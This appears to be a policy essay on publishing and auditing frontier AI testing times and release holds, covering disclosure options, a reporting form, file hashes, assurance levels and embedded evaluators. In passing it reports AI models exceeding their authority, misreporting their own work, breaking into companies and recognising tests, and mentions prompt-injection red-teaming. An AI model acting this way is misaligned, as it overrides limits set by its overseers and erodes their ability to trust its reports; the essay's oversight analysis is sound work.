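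They also seem to think that durations matter less than other facts. They considered asking developers how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority than asking what the model does, how independently it works and how the company monitors it. None of their four most important questions is about time. This ranking suggests that people who favour more disclosure might prefer to ask for other facts, since developers have limited patience for such requests, although it isn't a judgement on testing times before release.

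The usual reply is to publish the context as well, including the version tested, the kind of access and the tests run. Many readers will still look only at the number. But people can also be misled when there are no official figures. In November 2026, some reporters confused a delay to training with a delay to a finished model, and a dated record would have made that mistake easier to correct.

The industry comment also objects to guaranteed testing by outsiders before release. The second draft of the code would have required developers to give external evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models and, on request, enough time, engineering support and computing power. According to the comment, this went far beyond existing norms, under which companies choose a few assessors and give them access under strict conditions. The comment proposes that the code instead recognise outside research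 done after release, including through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

A developer that preferred this approach would look bad in a table of access windows, because its figure for outside testing before release might be zero. It could publish that figure and explain that it relied on its own staff before release and on outsiders afterwards. Readers might accept this for a minor update, but they should be less satisfied with it for a powerful open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights if a bug bounty reveals a severe problem. Despite the industry's objection, the final code still expects developers to give evaluators adequate time and access.

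### The burden on small developers

Tech Trenches objects that the law Amodei proposes would impose the same overhead on Anthropic and on companies trying to catch up with far less money. It says Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share offering, can easily afford government testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days. The industry comment likewise complained that reports every six months would take safety engineers away from their work to produce redundant documents.

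Publishing a few dates costs far less than any of that. Charnock and colleagues expect setting up the records to account for most of the cost of their own, much longer reports, and later reports to cost comparatively little. Evaluators and developers usually already have the access dates in their emails. A record of planned launches needs more care because someone has to decide which updates count.

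The larger burden would be indirect. If customers came to expect four weeks of outside testing, a small developer might have to pay for it or lose sales, even though the law required it only to report the time. Lawmakers could exempt companies with low revenue, as California does from its fuller duties. But an exemption based on revenue alone would sometimes excuse a small company that had built a dangerous model.

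### Four arrangements compared

Governments and developers could choose among at least four arrangements:

- immediate publication: the developer publishes testing dates on the day of release, and each hold when it decides on it
- delayed publication: the developer publishes the same facts later, for example 90 days after release, with a final deadline for models that it never releases
- confidential reports: the developer gives the details to a regulator, which publishes only totals for all developers
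- voluntary disclosure: each developer publishes what it likes, which is roughly the position today

| Objection | Immediate publication | Delayed publication | Confidential reports | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures become targets | Remains | Remains | Smaller, with no public ranking | Smaller, since developers can stay silent |
| Publishing holds punishes caution | Remains | Smaller | Mostly gone | Gone |
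| Publishing holds rewards theatre | Smaller, if planned dates are on record | Smaller still, since the news is old | Remains for separate announcements | Remains in full |
| Launch plans are secret | Remains for holds | Mostly gone | Mostly gone, unless the totals give them away | Gone |
| Details reveal a weakness | Remains for holds | Mostly gone, if the delay lasts until the repair | Mostly gone, unless the report leaks | Gone |
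| Numbers mislead | Remains | Remains | Smaller for the regulator, remains for totals | Remains |
| Small developers bear a heavier burden | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone |

Voluntary disclosure avoids the most objections, but mainly because developers can escape every drawback by publishing nothing. They can also choose when to publish. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The safety team's warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reached the public through the press. Voluntary disclosure therefore gives regulators little evidence and rivals little reassurance, and the developers with the shortest tests have the least reason to take part.

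Confidential reports would give a regulator almost everything it needs, but publishing only combined figures would be of little use to anyone trying to compare companies. Suppose six developers report their testing times. If five tested for 23 days and one for five, the published average would be 20 days, and nobody outside the regulator would know that one developer had tested for only five. Combined figures for holds could reveal too much, because there are so few frontier developers. If the regulator announced one safety hold in a quarter when only one expected model had failed to appear, people could guess whose it was.

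Delayed publication would still include names, so staff could still warn their managers that the dates will come out eventually, but customers would get the information late. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. With a 90-day delay, Opus 5.5's testing dates would have appeared in late December, after many customers had chosen between the two.

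This loss matters much more for testing times than for holds. A customer can use a new model's testing time immediately when deciding whether to buy it, but can't buy a model that the developer is still holding back. The main arguments for secrecy also apply to holds but hardly to testing times. Immediate publication therefore suits testing times, though it doesn't prevent padding or misreading.

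For holds, it would be better to require a prompt confidential report and later publication. The regulator would learn of the hold while it could still ask questions. The public would learn the planned release date, the length of the hold and the reason for it once the developer had released the model and repaired the fault. Cancelled models need a fixed publication deadline, because otherwise the developer would never have to publish anything about them. An unrepaired weakness might justify an extension, but the regulator should decide, since the developer has an interest in waiting.

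## How reports could be made comparable and checked

Readers can't compare figures if each developer counts days in its own way, and they have to take a date on trust if nobody outside the company can see the records behind it. A standard form would remove most of these differences in counting. Checking the entries is harder because it requires evidence that the developer doesn't fully control.

### A form with seven fields

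A form would need at least about seven fields for a reader to compare two developers. A developer would start one form for each planned launch and add a line for every team that tested the model, including its own staff.

| Field | What goes in it | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Each version tested, and the version released, with its release date | A month with an early checkpoint passes for a month with the released model |
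| Access dates | The first and last day each team could use each version | "Three weeks" could mean 15 days or 21 |
| Active testing time | The days on which the team prepared, ran or analysed tests | Days when the model sat unused count as testing |
| Kind of access | Safeguards on or off, view of the model's reasoning, limits on queries | A capped account looks as good as full access |
| Results date | The day the findings reached the people who could stop the launch | Findings that came too late look influential |
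| Planned date | The launch date on record before testing, and every later change | The developer can hide a delay or invent one |
| Hold | The date of the decision, every reason for it, and the condition for ending it | A shortage of servers passes for caution, or a hold quietly becomes a cancellation |

Some of these fields need a counting rule. A day of active testing could be one on which at least one member of the team worked on the evaluation, so a weekend when a test runs unattended would not count. The evaluator should supply the number of active days. Results often arrive in stages, so the developer should enter the dates of both the first serious warning and the final findings.

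The planned date is the most awkward entry because the developer has to record it before seeing the test results, yet a date set a year ahead is little more than a guess. A reasonable deadline for recording it is the day the first team starts formal tests on a version the developer might release.

The fields are more useful together than alone. Suppose Developer A gives outside evaluators access for 30 days, but they have the released version only for the last four and deliver their results the day before launch. Developer B gives its evaluators 12 days, all with the released version, and they report a week before launch. Most readers would put more trust in Developer B's testing, although Developer A would look more careful if the reports gave only the length of access.

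Every field should have an entry, even if the entry is "none", "unknown" or "withheld". As in California's new reports on self-driving cars, a blank should not be used to mean "nothing happened".

### The form for GPT-5 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Two OpenAI models show how much of the form outsiders can complete from public facts. The GPT-5 column covers only METR's evaluation.

| Field | GPT-5 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
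|---|---|---|
| Versions | A first checkpoint, then blank; released 7 August 2025 | Blank; not released |
| Access dates | From 10 July 2025; last day blank | Blank |
| Active testing time | "Three weeks"; number of days blank | Blank |
| Kind of access | The model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist; query limits blank | OpenAI's own internal tests; the rest blank |
| Results date | Preliminary results to OpenAI on 1 August; date they reached the decision-makers blank | Blank, but no later than 28 September 2026 |
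| Planned date | Blank | October 2026, with no day and no earlier public record |
| Hold | None known | The model fell short in staying within its authority and in reporting its work; decision date and end condition blank |

METR's line for GPT-5 is among the fullest that anyone could write for a frontier model, but every field except the last has gaps. The last entry is also weak because, without a planned release date, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the 7 August release was early, late or on time.

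Other teams' lines on the form would contain less information. According to miclchen, Microsoft's red team spent "several weeks" testing several checkpoints of GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, and another group spent two weeks on prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model reads). Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its work doesn't count as independent. Naming the team on each line would let readers see this.

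The public knows something about the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra but almost nothing about its testing. October was reported as the planned release month at the same time as the news that OpenAI had shelved the model, so readers can't tell when OpenAI chose that month or how firm the plan was. OpenAI presumably has most of the missing dates in its records.

### New models and small updates

Any comparison of testing times has to account for how much is new in each model, because a long test of a small update may be wasteful and a short test of a very new model may miss a lot.

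One existing standard, AEF-1, already does so to some extent. In the passage that miclchen quotes, it estimates that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems". AEF-1 is presumably the new standard for independent evaluations announced in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the launch of a network of independent evaluation organisations of the same name.

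The EU's code gives the same number, but the AEF-1 passage ties its figure to novelty, so it gives no figure for a close copy of a familiar model. Both figures rest on professional judgement. Evaluators are well placed to judge how long their work takes, but they also have an interest in longer access.

Averages across a developer's models would hide the difference between new models and updates. Suppose Developer C releases one new flagship after 20 days of testing and four small updates after five days each. Its average is eight days. Developer D releases one new flagship after 15 days and one small update after three, so its average is nine. Developer D has the higher average even though it spent less time testing each kind of model.

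One possible correction is to divide the days of testing by a score for how novel the model is. But the developer would have a strong reason to argue for a low score, and there is no agreed way to measure novelty. A model can score about the same as its predecessor on benchmarks and still need new tests, for example because it can now work unattended for days or has learned to recognise the old tests.

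A simpler approach would be to leave the day counts as they are and have the developer name the earlier model whose tests it relies on and the main changes since then. Readers could then compare flagships with flagships and updates with updates. The evaluator should be able to add a note if it disagrees with the developer's description. This wouldn't settle what counts as a small update, which METR also found hard to define, but readers could see where the developer and evaluator disagree.

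### The Transparency Index

Researchers have compared AI companies' openness for several years without asking about testing time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks and release; and how people use it.

The team contacted 23 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, wrote their own reports. The team compiled reports for another six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could respond before the scores became final, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

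The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two years, the team made some of the others stricter, and in 2025 it also scored companies that had not volunteered, so the fall is less clear evidence of growing secrecy than it seems. Still, Wan and colleagues found cases where a company had stopped publishing some information.

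Companies did comparatively well on the eight release indicators, averaging 69%. Seven of the 13 disclosed the stages of a model's release. Nine had a public roadmap of coming models, features or products, so companies don't keep all their plans secret, though a roadmap doesn't have to include launch dates.

A company can do well on these indicators without giving the dates of any particular launch. Wan and colleagues quote Google's description of its release stages, in which deployment "may start with testing internally" before the model goes to trusted testers and then a small group of users. This is a useful description of Google's general method, but it contains no dates and would read the same whether testing took two days or two months. Google met about seven of the eight release indicators, yet miclchen's compilation has only a vague phrase about how long outsiders tested one of Google's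 models.

None of the 100 indicators covers how long testing took or whether the company postponed a launch, though one covers how long the final training run took. Adding two more, one for the dates of testing and one for holds, would be easy. An index of this kind has an advantage over a ranking by length of testing, because a company would get the point for publishing its testing dates whatever they were, so it would gain nothing by leaving a model idle for two weeks.

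The Index also has a sensible rule for missing information. A company that lacks a fact because a partner holds it can still earn the point by saying so and naming the partner. A developer that doesn't have an evaluator's active testing time could do the same.

The weak point of voluntary reporting is participation. Seven companies submitted reports in 2025, down from fourteen in 2024. One company that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy. Companies would probably give the same excuses for not filling in a voluntary form on testing times. Outsiders could fill in some of the form, and software would help. For five of the six companies that sent no report, the indicators on which only an AI agent found relevant information outnumbered those on which only the researchers did. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check what it found.

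Governments are working on common rules for evaluators. AISI reports that an international network of government institutes has completed its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators, partly to make evaluations easier to compare. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to "maximize transparency" by default and to publish enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. Access dates and versions would fit well among these details.

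### A pause that outsiders cannot see

A fully completed form can still be false. Tech Trenches raised this objection about Anthropic's delay to pre-training, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day in January when the work starts. The post concludes, "There is no version of this calendar that anyone else can audit." It makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build future ones, because Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the wait or publish a log of which jobs used the model.

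The objection applies to release holds as much as to training, and it fairly described the situation when Amodei's essay came out. But Anthropic chooses to keep its calendar secret, and it has already given outsiders access to more sensitive records. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of METR's report, lists forecasts for future models and the computing power used in training among the data. METR was studying how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not whether a launch or training run was late, but an auditor with similar access could have looked into that too.

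At least five kinds of evidence could help.

| Evidence | What it can show | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | When an evaluator's account opened and closed | Edit its own copy, or open the account early with a poor version |
| Timestamps on test runs | When tests ran, and on which version | Change the clock or the files, or run trivial tests |
| Fingerprints of model files | That a particular version existed by a certain day | Leave the version idle, or change the filters around it |
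| Dated plans lodged in advance | Which launch date the developer had on paper | Lodge a date that nobody intended to meet |
| Dates published by evaluators | When outsiders had access, in their own words | Use its contract to keep the dates out |

Access logs are easy to check because both the developer and the evaluator hold them. If a developer misreported the first access date by a week, the evaluator's emails would show the error. Timestamps on internal tests are harder to check because the developer owns the computers. They are more convincing if the tests run on a cloud company's machines and that company keeps its own records.

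A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single number in the model gives a completely different string. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the string, so a developer could give an auditor the fingerprint on 1 March without revealing anything about the model. If the file it releases in April has the same fingerprint, the developer had finished that version by 1 March.

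This makes it very hard to exaggerate the time from final version to release by backdating, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the file in the meantime. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, a process called quantization, and the compressed file has a different fingerprint. The developer would therefore have to lodge the fingerprints of the version it serves to customers, the system prompt and the filters. Someone with access to the company's systems would then have to confirm that these are the files in use.

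The same method works for planned dates. The developer writes down the launch date, publishes the document's fingerprint and reveals the document after the launch. But a year has only 365 days, so a rival could calculate the fingerprint for every possible date and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the document before calculating the fingerprint. The developer could also cheat by submitting ten documents with different dates and later revealing the most convenient one, so the auditor should number the documents and require the developer to reveal them all. If both sides trust the auditor, it is simpler for the developer to give the auditor the date.

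An auditor could check whether a developer really intended to release on the planned date by comparing that date with records that are hard to fake, such as server bookings, advertising contracts and promises to customers. If a developer claims to have postponed a March launch but had reserved no servers for March, the claim is doubtful.

Anthropic's training delay would leave traces of this sort. Pre-training a frontier model occupies a very large number of chips for a long time, so records of computing power would show whether such a run had begun in November. The main difficulty is deciding which run to count, because developers test their methods in smaller runs first and could call the opening weeks of the real run an experiment. One solution is to count from the first day of the run that produces the finished model, which should be traceable afterwards from the saved checkpoints.

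The 14-day wait is harder to check. Logs could show every job that used the new model during those days. But Anthropic exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and much research on making models reliable also makes them more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt. The evaluator would have to read about the projects and talk to the researchers, because a timestamp can't show what a job was for.

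### How much assurance dates and reasons need

Dates and reasons therefore call for different kinds of audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as rigorous verification by an outside party with deep, secure access to non-public information. They propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the confidence an audit can give.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Whether it is possible now |
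|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | See more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted about the company's systems and procedures | Not yet |
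| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

AAL-1 should be enough to check when an outside evaluator had access to the model, because the evaluator has its own record of those dates. AAL-1 may also be enough for the release date, which customers can see for themselves.

Checking the planned date, the dates of internal tests and the day the results reached the decision-makers requires something closer to AAL-2, because only the company has these records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to governance records, computing allocation and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope. An auditor with that access could check whether a date appears in several independent records made at the time, which would be better evidence than one spreadsheet prepared for the auditor.

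An AAL-2 audit can give only partial confidence in a developer's stated reason for holding a release. An auditor could confirm that executives received a bad test result on Monday and postponed the launch on Tuesday, and that the minutes mention the result. But if the auditor also discovered that the servers weren't ready, it couldn't be sure that the executives would have waited for the safeguards had the servers been available. Ruling out staged minutes or coached interviews would take AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide, and even AAL-4 couldn't establish what executives would have done in different circumstances. Auditors should therefore be willing to write that a reason is consistent with the records, without certifying it as the real one.

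An audit's conclusions can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. The date of first access won't change, but a finding that a release is still on hold, or that the safeguards are ready, may be wrong within days.

Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do evaluations and could benefit if audits became normal. This is a reason to look closely at the paper's recommendations on how much auditing is necessary. It matters less for the scale, which includes a fairly open account of what auditors can't yet do.

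### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator working inside a developer could check many of these records as part of its ordinary work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which outsiders get access to systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

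Two early cases show that access can be limited even on site. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, the first assessment of this kind, involved only one person. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

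Charnock and colleagues write that such assessments can have a fixed or flexible length or be continuous, and can take place when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after an incident, or unannounced. Continuous access is by far the best for checking holds, because the evaluator sees the company's plan before anyone has a reason to change it. An evaluator who arrives in June can only reconstruct what the company planned in March.

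They also list four options for what the public learns:

- nothing about the assessment
- a statement that it took place
- a summary report
- a detailed report

They recommend a detailed report at least every three months, covering the scope, findings, evidence and limits of the work and any recommendations that the developer has not yet acted on. Such a report could easily include dates. Even a bare statement could give the purpose of the engagement and its first and last day, and the evaluator should be free to publish those details if the developer blocks the findings. Readers would then know, for example, that someone had examined a model for six days and that the results were missing, which they could not tell if nobody announced the engagement.

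On 30 November 2026, Johnson reported that Anthropic had embedded outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. According to The Indian Express, Amodei described the role in September as verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. He wanted evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Evaluators in this role could also check a company's claim that it is holding a release.

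OpenAI's Sam Altman has also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support but have not made a commitment. The public terms for Anthropic's evaluators still contain little detail. "Employee-like access" might not include launch plans, since most employees of a large company don't see the minutes of release decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose a more useful standard, under which evaluators would get the same access as the staff who assess the same risks, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing anything else they asked for.

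They would have embedded evaluators start with the monitoring and security of internal agents and the alignment of models, and mention compliance with future pacing commitments as something evaluators could examine later. That order makes sense if evaluators are scarce, but checking a few dates would take little of their time and wouldn't have to wait until the harder work is finished.

### Who pays and who may publish

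An evaluator may go easy on a developer if it fears losing its access or its fee. METR relies on donations and doesn't take fees, but Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. METR therefore still has a reason to please developers.

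Accenture, by contrast, is a commercial firm that advises other businesses on technology. Readers of its findings would want to know whether it is paid for this work and what other business it does with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose such relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between a developer and an auditor. They propose a body to supervise the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

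Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for assessments, because philanthropy is too small and unpredictable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, would help start the fund. A common fund would weaken the link between one developer's payment and one evaluator's income, but less so if the industry body also chose who evaluates whom. For the disclosure of dates, who chooses the evaluator may matter more than who pays, since a developer that picks its own evaluator can pick one that doesn't ask for the planned launch date.

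The right to publish is at least as important as independence. The best-documented terms come from METR's study of Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this work began earlier and is separate from the embedded evaluators, but its terms are still a useful precedent.

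According to METR's account, republished by uncutnews.ch, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration.

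McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument for withholding research methods, but a weak one for withholding the dates when an evaluator had access to a model that is already on sale.

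But a right to redact everything that isn't public would also cover those dates and any planned launch date the evaluator came across. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether METR or OpenAI left the dates out of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The contract should settle this before the work begins, perhaps by listing a few facts that the evaluator may always publish once the model is out: who did the work and for what purpose, the first and last day of access, the versions tested, and whether the evaluator finished. The evaluator could publish facts about a hold later, when the developer has fixed the problem.

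Charnock and colleagues propose a narrower right to redact than Anthropic had. The developer would see the report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely look bad. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the removed passages matter to its conclusions.

An evaluator that believes a developer has published a false date or reason also needs a way to report it. Under the same proposal, it would first raise serious concerns with a senior employee responsible for safety. If that failed, it would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government authority. The evaluator should also be able to publish a correction to a false entry on a public form, because customers and officials who read the form would otherwise keep relying on that entry.
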